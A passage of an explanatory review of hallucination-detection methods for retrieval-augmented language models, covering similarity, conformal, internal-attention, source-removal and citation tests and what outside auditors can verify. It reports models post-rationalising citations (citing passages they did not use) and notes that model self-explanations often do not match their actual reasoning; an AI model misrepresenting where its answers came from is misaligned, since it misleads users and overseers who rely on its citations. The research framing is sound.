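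Factual errors are hard to detect with embeddings because embedding models learn to place texts close together when they share a topic and appear in similar contexts, whether or not they are true. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" share a topic and differ by only one word. Changing a date or amount, or adding or removing "not", may move the embedding even less, although it can reverse the meaning.

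A source document doesn't necessarily help. By the triangle inequality,

|θ(wrong answer, source) − θ(right answer, source)| ≤ θ(wrong answer, right answer)

If the wrong answer is 3° from the right one, their angles to the question or the source can't differ by more than 3°. If the right answer is 60° from the question and 40° from the source, its SGI is 1.5. The wrong answer is then between 57° and 63° from the question and between 37° and 43° from the source, so its SGI is between 1.33 and 1.70, and it would still count as well grounded.

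This is a problem for one of Marín's recommendations. He argues that a factual error becomes detectable once the source contains the right figure, because the error is then unfaithful to the source. An entailment model might detect the conflict, but SGI measures only how closely the answer resembles the source. The same limit applies to any score that compares texts by representing each one as a single vector.

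His evidence on factual errors is also less clear than the theory. He reports an AUROC of 0.478 for SGI on TruthfulQA, but he tested only the angle between the question and the answer, which is the numerator of the SGI formula. DGI reached 0.76 on TruthfulQA when its verified pairs came from that benchmark, but this advantage vanished when the pairs came from elsewhere. The true and false answers may differ in style, which would explain this result.

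### A guarantee on missed errors and what it costs

A detector can guarantee that it will catch most hallucinations if it is allowed to raise enough false alarms. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, used this trade-off to test source comparison. He defined three risk scores, each of which rises as the match with the source gets worse:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Retrieval-Attribution Divergence | One minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document |
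| Semantic Entailment Calibration | One minus the support for the answer's least supported sentence |
| Token-Level Factual Grounding | Share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the source |

The second score is one minus the minimum in the bridge example, calculated over sentences instead of claims. Sinha averaged the three scores and set a threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past examples to limit future errors. With 600 known hallucinations and a target of missing at most 5%, the detector uses their 31st lowest score as the threshold and flags any new answer that scores at least as high.

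The guarantee assumes that a new hallucination comes from the same distribution as the 600. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 601 places in the combined order. The detector misses the hallucination only if its score is among the lowest 31, which has a probability of 31/601, or 5.2%. This is slightly above 5% because Sinha's formula rounds the position up to 31. A strict 5% limit would require the 30th lowest score. The guarantee doesn't hold if the new hallucinations come from a different model or task, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

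The false alarms varied enormously between datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because they belong to another question. Their average risk score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for the faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for hallucinated answers and 0.30 for faithful ones. Catching 95% of those hallucinations required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every faithful answer in the test.

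Such a detector would be useless in practice. If it performed as it did on RAGTruth, it would flag about 47 wrong answers and 833 right ones in the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 errors. Only about 5% of its flags would be correct, which is barely better than picking answers at random.

Sinha describes the hallucinations in the last three datasets as real, unlike the synthetic ones in Natural Questions. This is questionable for HaluEval, whose errors are deliberate fabrications. RAGTruth is better evidence, but the test included only 65 faithful answers, so the plausible range for the false-alarm rate is 77% to 94%. The WikiBio figure is very uncertain because 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations, leaving at most about 20 faithful ones.

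On HaluEval, when Sinha relaxed the target, the detector caught 81% of hallucinations but still flagged 90% of faithful answers. Flagging 81% of all answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations with fewer false alarms. A lack of information in the score doesn't explain why it flagged faithful answers more often than hallucinations at these thresholds. One possible cause is a difference in length or style between the true and false answers.

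Marín's AUROC of about 0.8 for SGI on HaluEval looks much better partly because Sinha's target is so strict. If SGI scores for faithful and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the hallucinations would also flag about two thirds of the faithful answers.

Other methods did better on HaluEval. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of hallucinations and flagged 57% of faithful answers. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught just 67% of hallucinations. Sinha's detector would still have flagged about 78% of faithful answers if its threshold had been relaxed to a similar catch rate. The judge therefore did better than Sinha's detector on this dataset, even at similar catch rates, but it fell far below the original 95% target.

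Sinha concludes that similarity and entailment both fail on realistic errors and that detection needs reasoning. The evidence is stronger against similarity than against entailment. His entailment score compared the answer with the documents but left out the question, which puts short answers at a disadvantage. Combining two entailment models also nearly halved the false alarms. The judge had to reply with a single word, so its success doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary.

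### An index of evidence sufficiency

The Evidence Sufficiency Index (ESI) tries to improve on similarity by combining three signals. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, defines them as follows:

- Uptake (U) measures how much the source changes the probability that the model gives to its answer.
- Stress (S) measures how much the entailment model's verdict on a claim changes after a paraphrase.
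- Conflict (C) is the probability that a paraphrased claim contradicts the original answer, using the worst paraphrase for each claim.

ESI is their harmonic mean:

ESI = 3 / (1/U + 1/S + 1/C)

Bhatt chose the harmonic mean because he regards evidence as only as strong as its weakest part. But the formula as printed doesn't capture this, because the ESI rises with stress and conflict, which are bad signs, as well as with uptake, which is a good one. An answer with an uptake of 0.8 and with stress and conflict of 0.1 gets an ESI of 0.14. If stress and conflict rise to 0.8, the ESI rises to 0.80, although the answer has become less reliable. Replacing S and C with 1 − S and 1 − C would correct this, giving an ESI of 0.86 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Uptake would also need rescaling, because the divergence that defines it has no upper limit.

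The experiment used 200 examples from HaluBench, half of them hallucinations. An untrained version of the wider detector reached an AUROC of 0.80, and the best trained version, which used additional signals, reached 0.87. Neither figure is for ESI alone. A simple average of the signals scored 0.48, which Bhatt attributes to complex interactions between them. A simpler possible explanation is that some signals point in opposite directions and cancel out when averaged.

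With 100 answers of each kind, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between versions mean little. Label quality is also a concern, as Sardana used only four of HaluBench's datasets because he found widespread annotation errors in the rest. Bhatt compares his AUROC of 0.87 with Lynx's accuracy of 87.4% on the full benchmark, but these are different measures on different numbers of examples. ESI is best treated as a proposal, since it still needs a corrected formula and a test of its own.

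### An information budget for yes-or-no judgements

The scores described so far measure how well an answer matches its evidence. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, ask whether the evidence is sufficient for the model to answer. They observe that a model's verdict can change when the same passages are reordered. Averaging a model's probabilities over 16 orders made its predictions more accurate, though the gain was about ten times larger for Qwen2-7B than for Llama-3.1-8B. Any judge that reads several passages together may have the same problem.

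Their method applies to judgements with two outcomes, such as whether the evidence supports a claim. The model reads the passages in several orders and gives a probability of success for each. The lowest of these, q, serves as a cautious prior. If p is the target reliability, the required information is

required = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the prior, measured in nats, which are units of information based on the natural logarithm. With a prior of 0.10 and a target error of 0.05, p is 0.95 and

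required = 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.90) = 2.139 − 0.145 = 1.994 nats

The rule permits an answer if the measured information is at least the required amount. A measurement of 2.0 nats gives a ratio of 2.0/1.994, just over 1, so the system may answer. With a prior of 0.02, the requirement rises to 3.519 nats. The same measurement then gives a ratio of 0.57, so the system should abstain or look for more evidence.

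The measured amount is the divergence between a reference verdict and the model's probabilities, averaged over the orders. If the reference verdict is a definite success, each order contributes −ln(qₖ), where qₖ is the model's probability of success for that order. For example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 across three orders give an average of 2.01 nats, so the rule permits an answer. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.40 give the same average, but the rule rejects them because the lowest is 0.02.

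This example shows that the name "information budget" can mislead. The budget gets larger when the model gives the right outcome a lower probability, so it doesn't measure how much information the evidence supplies. In a randomised experiment, each additional supporting passage reduced the budget by about 0.375 nats, and hallucinations became less common. Chlon and colleagues regard this as support for their theory, but it means that a larger budget isn't a sign of better evidence.

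The rule's decision also depends heavily on the reference verdict. If that verdict is a definite success and every order gives the same probability, the rule permits an answer for any probability between about 0.0015 and 0.98, where the lower limit comes from a cap of 6 nats on each measurement. A model that gives the right outcome a 1% chance would pass. When the reference verdict is success, the rule therefore mainly tests whether the orders disagree.

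Chlon and colleagues set three conditions for using the method. The order of the evidence must not matter to the task, which rules out a sequence of instructions. The judgement must have two outcomes, although a multiple-choice or programming task qualifies if the question is whether the answer is correct. A database lookup, a software test, a verifier with known calibration or a similar check must supply the reference verdict. The method doesn't cover free text without such a check.

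The study tested the rule on 528 held-out items with a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The model abstained on 24% of them, and the hallucination rate among the rest was between 0.0% and 0.7%. Accuracy on the answered items was still only 80.5%, which is possible because the study's definition of hallucination doesn't cover every wrong answer. The measured amount also came from the correct labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A team would need a reliable verifier to compute it without those labels, and could often act on that verifier's verdict directly.

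## Measuring whether the model used its source

Suppose an insurer gives a language model its current policy document, and a customer asks how much of a claim she has to pay herself. The model answers "£250", which matches the document, and an entailment model gives the answer a support score of 0.97. But older documents in the model's training data also contained the £250 figure, so it may have answered from memory. Comparing the answer with the current document can't show whether the model used it, because the answer would be the same either way.

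Support is enough for the customer, who needs the right figure regardless of how the model arrived at it. Use matters more to whoever runs the system. If the insurer raises the amount to £300 next month, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old figure. A support check on each new answer would catch that mistake when it happens, but only a measure of use could reveal the risk beforehand. Use also matters to an engineer looking for the passage that caused a model's error, and to readers who take a citation as a record of where an answer came from.

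Some researchers look for use inside the model. Others change the source and observe what happens to the answer.

### Attention to the source

Attention is a natural place to start, because it carries information from the source to the token that the model is writing. Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared the weight that falls on the prompt with the weight that falls on the answer so far:

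lookback ratio = A(prompt) / [A(prompt) + A(answer)]

where A(prompt) is a head's average weight per token of the prompt, including the source, and A(answer) is its average weight per token of the answer. A linear classifier reads the ratios of all the heads, of which Llama-2-7B has 1,024, and estimates whether a stretch of text is hallucinated.

The ratio is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how long the answer already is. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a 1,000-token prompt and 40% on the 50 tokens written so far. The average weights per token are 0.0006 and 0.008, so the ratio is only 0.07, although most of the attention went to the prompt. With the same split after 200 tokens, the ratio is 0.23. This dependence on length is a concern because some attention-based detectors for image captions turned out to rely mostly on position in the text.

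Chuang and colleagues trained the lookback classifier on either news summaries or answers to questions and tested it on the other task. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the text, and GPT-4o marked the errors. When the test supplied the boundaries of each span, the AUROC was 0.85 on summaries and 0.82 on question answering, about the same as for a classifier that read hidden states. In practice, users don't have these boundaries. With windows of eight tokens instead, the lookback classifier fell to 0.66 on both tasks, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 for the hidden-state classifier at its usual best layer. But on the tasks they were trained on, the hidden-state classifier scored 0.97 and 0.95 in these windows, and the lookback classifier scored 0.87 and 0.85.

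The lookback classifier can also move to another model. A linear regression matched the attention heads of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 to those of the smaller one. The classifier trained on the smaller model then reached 0.74 and 0.78 on marked spans from an unfamiliar task, compared with 0.84 on both for a classifier trained on the larger model. Researchers still work with lookback ratios, for example in *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new language models through their attention.

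### ReDeEP and the balance between source and memory

An attention head may attend to the right passage without the information affecting the answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to measure whether the model retains that information and how much it adds from memory. To estimate what it adds from memory, they used the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector after attention. Earlier research suggests that these layers store much of what a model learned in training.

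ReDeEP works in five steps:

1. For each token of the answer and each selected attention head, find the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states of those source tokens and compute their cosine similarity to the hidden state of the answer token. This is the external context score, E.
3. For each selected feed-forward layer, convert the hidden states just before and just after it into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there.
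4. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This is the parametric knowledge score, P.
5. Average both scores over the answer and combine them:

risk = α × (sum of P over the selected layers) − β × (sum of E over the selected heads)

The positive weights α and β come from a regression on labelled answers. The risk is high when the feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the answer has little in common with the passages the heads attended to.

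The distance in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1 bit. Suppose the model gives "£250" a probability of 0.8 and "£300" a probability of 0.2 before a feed-forward layer, and the layer swaps the two probabilities. P is then 0.28. With one layer, one head, α = 1 and β = 0.5, an external context score of 0.7 gives a risk of 0.28 − 0.35 = −0.07. If the external context score is 0.2, the risk rises to 0.18.

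The divergence is symmetric, so in this example a layer that moves the prediction from "£300" to "£250" gets the same 0.28 as one that moves it back. If the document states £300, P is the same whether the layer overrides the source or helps the model follow it. A feed-forward layer also processes information that attention has just brought from the source, so not every change it makes comes from memory. Sun and colleagues call both scores proxies.

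Researchers found that 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B had higher external context scores on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. They also disturbed the heads that tend to copy information forward and amplified the late feed-forward layers. These changes affected the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers, which is evidence that the selected parts matter. According to their analysis, hallucinations arose mainly because the model lost information that the heads had attended to, and less often because the heads ignored it. If that is right, attention alone is a poor measure of whether the model used its source.

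As a detector, ReDeEP was slightly better than its rivals on RAGTruth and clearly better on most of Dolly, a set of tasks such as summarisation and questions about a supplied text. The table gives AUROCs, using the better of ReDeEP's two versions and the best competing method in each case:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best rival | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
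| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The closest competing method for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth was a semantic entropy probe, which does not separate the source from the model's memory. On that dataset, separating them seems to improve the explanation more than the accuracy. ReDeEP and Lookback Lens both date from 2024 and were tested on models that are now several generations old, so they matter today mainly as the starting point for later methods.

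### Testing whether a use score measures use

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, objected that the ReDeEP study linked its scores to hallucination without showing that they reflect the use of source or memory. Their own method replaces the source. The model reads the same answer once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and LUMINA compares the next-token probabilities at each position:

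E = Σ [P(u) − Q(u)] × [P(v) − Q(v)] × k(u, v)

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens u and v. P gives the probabilities with the real documents, and Q gives those with the random ones. k rises from 0 to 1 as the vectors for the two tokens become more similar. A large E means the documents strongly affected the prediction.

Suppose the real policy gives "£250" a probability of 0.9 and "£300" a probability of 0.1, while a random document gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the cosine similarity between the two tokens' vectors is 0.5, E is 0.18. If the similarity is 0.9, E is only 0.04, although the probabilities differ by the same amount. Tokens for different amounts or dates may well have similar vectors, so the score could understate how much the model used its source for the details that users care about.

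LUMINA's second score estimates how much the model relies on memory. It converts the hidden state at every layer into token probabilities and measures how late the prediction settles on the final token. Yeh and colleagues interpret late changes as a sign that the model is adding internal knowledge. The risk score weights both scores equally and needs no labelled answers for training.

The paper tested four predictions to check that the scores measure the model's use of its source and memory. For example, the source score should be higher for summaries than for answers to questions, and the memory score should be higher when the model receives no documents. All four predictions held for all four models. This is more validation than ReDeEP had, but the tests compare averages over more than 65,000 tokens. With that many tokens, even slight differences become statistically significant, and a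 score can be right on average without being reliable for a particular answer.

On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and was higher than ReDeEP's for three of the four models. The difference was much larger on HalluRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents, where LUMINA scored 0.92, 0.92 and 0.99 for three models and ReDeEP scored between 0.68 and 0.79. But length-normalised entropy, an ordinary uncertainty score, reached 0.91 and 0.92 for two of those models, so part of the gap is due to ReDeEP's weakness on HalluRAG.

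### When one model reads another's answer

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of ReDeEP's scores to FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, generated one set of answers, and GPT-4.1 mini generated the other. The internal scores for both sets came from Qwen3-0.6B. A classifier trained on the scores for Qwen's answers had an F1 of 0.75 on both sets.

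On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, GPT-5 acting as a judge had a similar F1 of 0.77, but the two detectors made very different errors. The published percentages correspond to 83 hallucinated answers. InterpDetect caught 78 of them and falsely flagged 46 good answers, while GPT-5 caught 55 and falsely flagged 5. InterpDetect would suit a team that can review many false alarms, but it is slow, taking an average of 42 seconds per example to compute the scores. Tan and his co-authors work for Pegasi AI, a company in this field, so an independent test would be useful.

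Qwen3-0.6B is a stand-in for GPT-4.1 mini, so its scores can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini used the source. Tan and colleagues assume that any model should rely more on the source when it reads an answer based on that source. Their F1 score suggests that the method works well enough to detect some hallucinations.

### Tracing an answer back to passages

ReDeEP and LUMINA estimate how much the model relied on its source and how much on its memory, but a reviewer usually wants to know which passage to read. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces each part of the answer back through the model using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for a generated token and, at each layer, divides that score among the inputs that contributed to it, keeping the total constant.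 The final shares estimate how much each earlier token contributed.

The method then groups tokens into fragments, such as sentences, and ignores words that carry little meaning. It links each answer fragment to the fragments of the source or earlier answer that contributed most to it. These links form the internal reasoning graph. A fine-tuned version of AlignScore then checks whether the linked fragments support each answer fragment and classifies it as a hallucination or not.

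Hu and colleagues tested the links on 100 examples by adding and removing fragments in order of their estimated contribution. The highest-ranked fragments affected the model's output much more than randomly chosen ones. This is more direct evidence that the model used the fragments than a correlation with hallucination labels would be.

The evidence on detection is harder to judge. On RAGTruth answers from two Llama models, the method's reported F1 was 0.77 and 0.82, against 0.74 and 0.76 for the best competing method. On Dolly answers from two Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.82 and 0.90, against 0.82 and 0.81. But the comparison appears uneven because the study describes its own method's recall as the share of correct answers that pass, while SelfCheckGPT's recall matches a count of hallucinated answers. On the second Llama model, a more lenient threshold passed every correct answer with a precision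 of 73%. That gives an F1 of 0.84, above the reported 0.82, so a detector can score higher on this measure by flagging fewer answers. The method is also slow because it computes gradients for every generated token.

### Taking memory out of the test

It is easier to tell whether a model used its source when the questions are about facts it can't have learned in training. For *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) collected facts from Wikipedia with references dated after 23 May 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested. They asked each model about these facts, sometimes providing the relevant passage and sometimes only similar but unhelpful ones. A correct and specific answer almost certainly came from the passage.

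RAGognizer attaches a small neural network to a middle layer of the model and trains it to predict whether each token is hallucinated. The training also adjusts adapters in the language model, using a combined objective:

total loss = error in predicting the next token + λ × error in detecting hallucinations

Training with λ set to 1 teaches the model to write good answers and to keep hallucinated and supported tokens apart in its hidden states. The share of Llama-2-7B's answers with hallucinations fell from 57% to 13%. For Qwen3-4B, a newer model that already rarely hallucinated, it fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

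With Qwen3-4B reading the answers, RAGognizer had a token-level AUROC of 0.93 on its own dataset, 0.90 on RAGTruth questions and 0.77 on HDM-Bench, another set of hallucinated answers. Lookback Lens scored 0.78 and 0.85 on the first two, even though Ridder and colleagues trained it separately for each. For whole answers, the two detectors scored almost the same on RAGognizer's dataset, 0.95 for RAGognizer and 0.94 for Lookback Lens.

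They also tested cases where the model had probably learned something about the subject in training. The AUROC for whole answers was 0.94 when the passage contradicted the model's memory, 0.96 when the two agreed and 0.69 when there was no passage. MiniCheck, which only compares text with its source, scored 0.95 and 0.98 in the first two cases, so a detector can do well there without measuring whether the model used the passage. RAGognizer's output doesn't measure this either, because it is a probability of hallucination, which in the insurance example should be low whether the model used the policy or its memory.

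### Removing parts of the source

An outside-in test avoids having to interpret attention or hidden states. If a passage led the model to write a claim, removing the passage should make the claim less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method:

1. Divide the source into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and compute the probability that the model gives to its original answer, or to one statement in it.
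3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the effect of each part:

ln[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original text, vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ is that part's attribution score. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits a linear model better than the probability because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, where an answer about the weather in Antarctica came from a text of 98 sentences, the method used 32 runs to identify two sentences as mainly responsible.

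Removing one sentence at a time would take 98 runs here and can miss duplicated evidence. Suppose two sentences both state the £250 figure, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing one sentence changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Random selections sometimes remove both. A linear fit to the answer's log-odds across the four possible combinations gives each sentence a weight of about 2.2, so both appear as sources of the answer.

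ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed text after each change to the prompt, but it doesn't need hidden states. A service that returns probabilities only for the tokens it has just generated doesn't provide this. A customer of such a service could generate a new answer each time part of the source is removed and compare the wording, but this is slower and less precise. Even with the right access, the method processes many tokens. For a 3,000-token source and a 300-token answer, 32 runs that each keep about half the source process about 58,000 tokens, although the model only has to read them, not generate them.

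Removing a passage shows whether the answer needed it, but the model may have used a passage it didn't need. If the model also learned the £250 figure in training, the answer may stay just as likely without the policy, and ContextCite will then attribute it to no passage, even if the model used the policy when it was available. An insurer worried about outdated answers could run a more direct test by changing £250 to £300 in a copy of the policy and checking whether the answer changes too.

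### Citations that come after the answer

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, but the model may not have used the documents it cites. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were post-rationalised, meaning the model answered from memory and added a matching document afterwards. Some systems search for citations only after writing the answer, so those citations can't show how the model arrived at it.

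Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in place of the original model, which had 104 billion parameters. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
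3. The model answers again, and they check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still available.

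The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, or about one in eight overall. On RAGTruth it moved in only 2.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 57%, both because the models differ and because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the same words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had added them to a passage.

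The experiment also included a control without the copied words. In the main test, none of the control answers cited the altered passage, so the copied words did cause the citations to move. When the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it somewhere, but all of them did so in the control, so the high rate does not show widespread post-rationalisation.

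A moved citation shows that the model can choose its citation by matching words, but the model may still have used the right article, rather than memory, for its original answer. A citation that stays the same doesn't prove that the model used its source, since a model answering from memory can still consistently cite the best match. The rates therefore measure how easily citations can be misdirected and are at best indirect evidence of how often models ignore their sources.

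Training for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The test was large enough to detect most changes of seven percentage points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

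### What each measure can attribute

Measures of use can identify a passage, a token in the answer, or a balance between source and memory, but none of them shows that the source supports the answer. Suppose the policy sets the customer's share at £250 for water damage and £500 for fire, and the model answers "£250" to a question about fire. Removing the water-damage clause would make that answer much less likely, so ContextCite would correctly identify the clause as the answer's source. The answer would still be wrong, and an entailment model that also sees the question should flag it.

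Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first kind of attribution contributive and the second corroborative. They suggest using both, and report that a model became much better at checking its own statements when it could consult the passages that ContextCite had identified. For a reviewer, this combination shows where a mistake came from as well as that it is one. The table compares what each kind of detector can provide:

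| Detector | Part of the answer | Passage | Source or memory | Support | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Token or name, if it scores them separately | None | No | Estimated risk only, if its training labels measured support | Hidden states |
| Disagreement score | The details that vary between answers | None | No | No | Several answers |
| Entailment score | Claim or sentence | The one that best supports or contradicts the claim | No | Yes, within the entailment model's accuracy | The answer and its source |
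| Internal use score | Token or fragment | In some designs, the one that contributed most | An estimated balance, in some designs | No, unless a separate check follows | Internal activations, and sometimes gradients |
| Source removal | Any chosen statement | The one whose removal makes the statement less likely | Whether the statement depends on the source | No | The probability of a fixed text, over dozens of runs |

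## Who can check a reliability score

The operator of a detector can inspect everything that goes into its score, but a customer who receives only a number, such as 0.62, has to trust it. Outsiders also differ in what they can access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically has the prompts, logs and retrieved documents, while a regulator investigating after an incident may have only inputs and outputs.

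An outsider can audit a score to the extent that the answer to these four questions is yes:

1. Can the outsider recompute the score?
2. Can the outsider understand what it measures?
3. Can the outsider contest a single flag?
4. Can the outsider detect that the detector has changed?

### Three scores under the four tests

Semantic entropy does well on the first two tests if the operator stores the sampled answers. In the earlier bridge example, anyone who accepts the grouping of the five answers can redo the calculation and get 1.37 bits.

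Without the stored answers, an outsider has to sample again. If the model's true probabilities for 1912, 1913 and 1908 are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, five new answers have an entropy of 1.37 bits only 21% of the time. All five agree, giving an entropy of zero, 8% of the time. A dishonest operator could keep drawing sets of five answers until all five matched, which would take about 13 sets on average, and store only the matching set. To rule this out, an outsider needs a log of every request.

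Entailment scores are the easiest to contest. The claim that the bridge closed for repairs in 1971 had a support score of 0.08, and a reader who doubts it can check the two passages. Recomputing the score requires the same entailment model, but this is simple if the model's weights are public. The reader can compare the claim with the passage but can't see why the model produced 0.08 and not 0.3, because the model is itself a neural network.

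A linear probe has a much simpler formula than an entailment model. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the weights fit in about 8 kilobytes, and anyone who has them and the hidden state can recompute the score. Outsiders rarely have the hidden state, though, and they can't confirm that a recorded one belongs to the answer unless they can run the model. The direction defined by the weights also has no evident meaning, so a customer can show that a flagged claim is true but can't point to a faulty step in how the probe scored it.

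An outsider can detect changes by periodically rescoring a fixed set of test cases. An entailment model or a probe on public weights should return almost identical numbers each time, so one clear difference reveals a change. Disagreement scores vary even when nothing has changed, so detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of questions with unanimous answers could take about 400 questions in each round.

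| Test | Disagreement score | Entailment score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | From stored answers | With the text and the same entailment model | With the hidden states, or with the model's weights |
| Understand | Yes | What it compares, but not how the model chose the number | The formula, but not what the direction means |
| Contest a flag | By showing that the answers mean the same | By comparing the claim with the passages | Only by checking the answer independently |
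| Detect a change | With many repeated questions | With a few fixed texts | With a few fixed texts, if the scorer accepts them |

### What commercial interfaces expose in late 2026

Every major provider returns text, which is enough for sampling and for comparing answers with documents. Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists options to return log probabilities for each output token and up to 20 alternatives, but support depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove these options unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no token probabilities.

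The same rule stops customers from setting the sampling temperature whenever reasoning is on. This affects disagreement scores too, because customers can't match the temperature used to choose the threshold.

Providers also change and retire hosted models. OpenAI has deprecated the "seed" option for repeatable sampling, which doesn't guarantee identical results anyway. It refers developers to a "system fingerprint" that signals backend changes. It has also announced that it will shut down GPT-4 on 23 October 2026 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. After a shutdown, customers can't resample the model's answers or rerun a score that used it as the judge.

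Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. In the Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the fields for log probabilities and the system fingerprint are listed as "always empty". According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, responses also leave out Claude's thinking, although Anthropic's main interface can return a summary of it.

Google, by contrast, began offering log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In a later forum post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes an error message from the platform saying that the feature is not supported for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The user reported that it had worked until that day. Another user reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API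 (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacks the settings for log probabilities. These are again users' reports, but the error message comes from Google's own system.

None of these documents describes a way to obtain hidden states. A customer who wants a probe therefore has to use an open model, run a stand-in model, or rely on a score the provider computes.

### Whether auditors need more than outputs

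Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs will miss serious problems. Auditors can't test every possible input, so their queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer who learns the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning.

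Auditors with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can search for failures more efficiently and examine what the model represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' political views. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal states whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than harmless answers are. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a more powerful classifier might succeed.

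They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. For a probe, the most important item would be the labelled answers it was trained on.

Developers worry that such access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run analyses through research interfaces without copying the weights, giving them secure rooms on the developer's premises, and holding them to confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

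Their argument is mainly about finding unknown failures in a model. Measuring the accuracy of a reliability score requires less access. An auditor who can grade a sample of scored answers can calculate AUROC and calibration, even if the score comes from a secret probe. But the auditor can't confirm that the operator will keep using that probe, or that it scores audit questions the same way as other questions.

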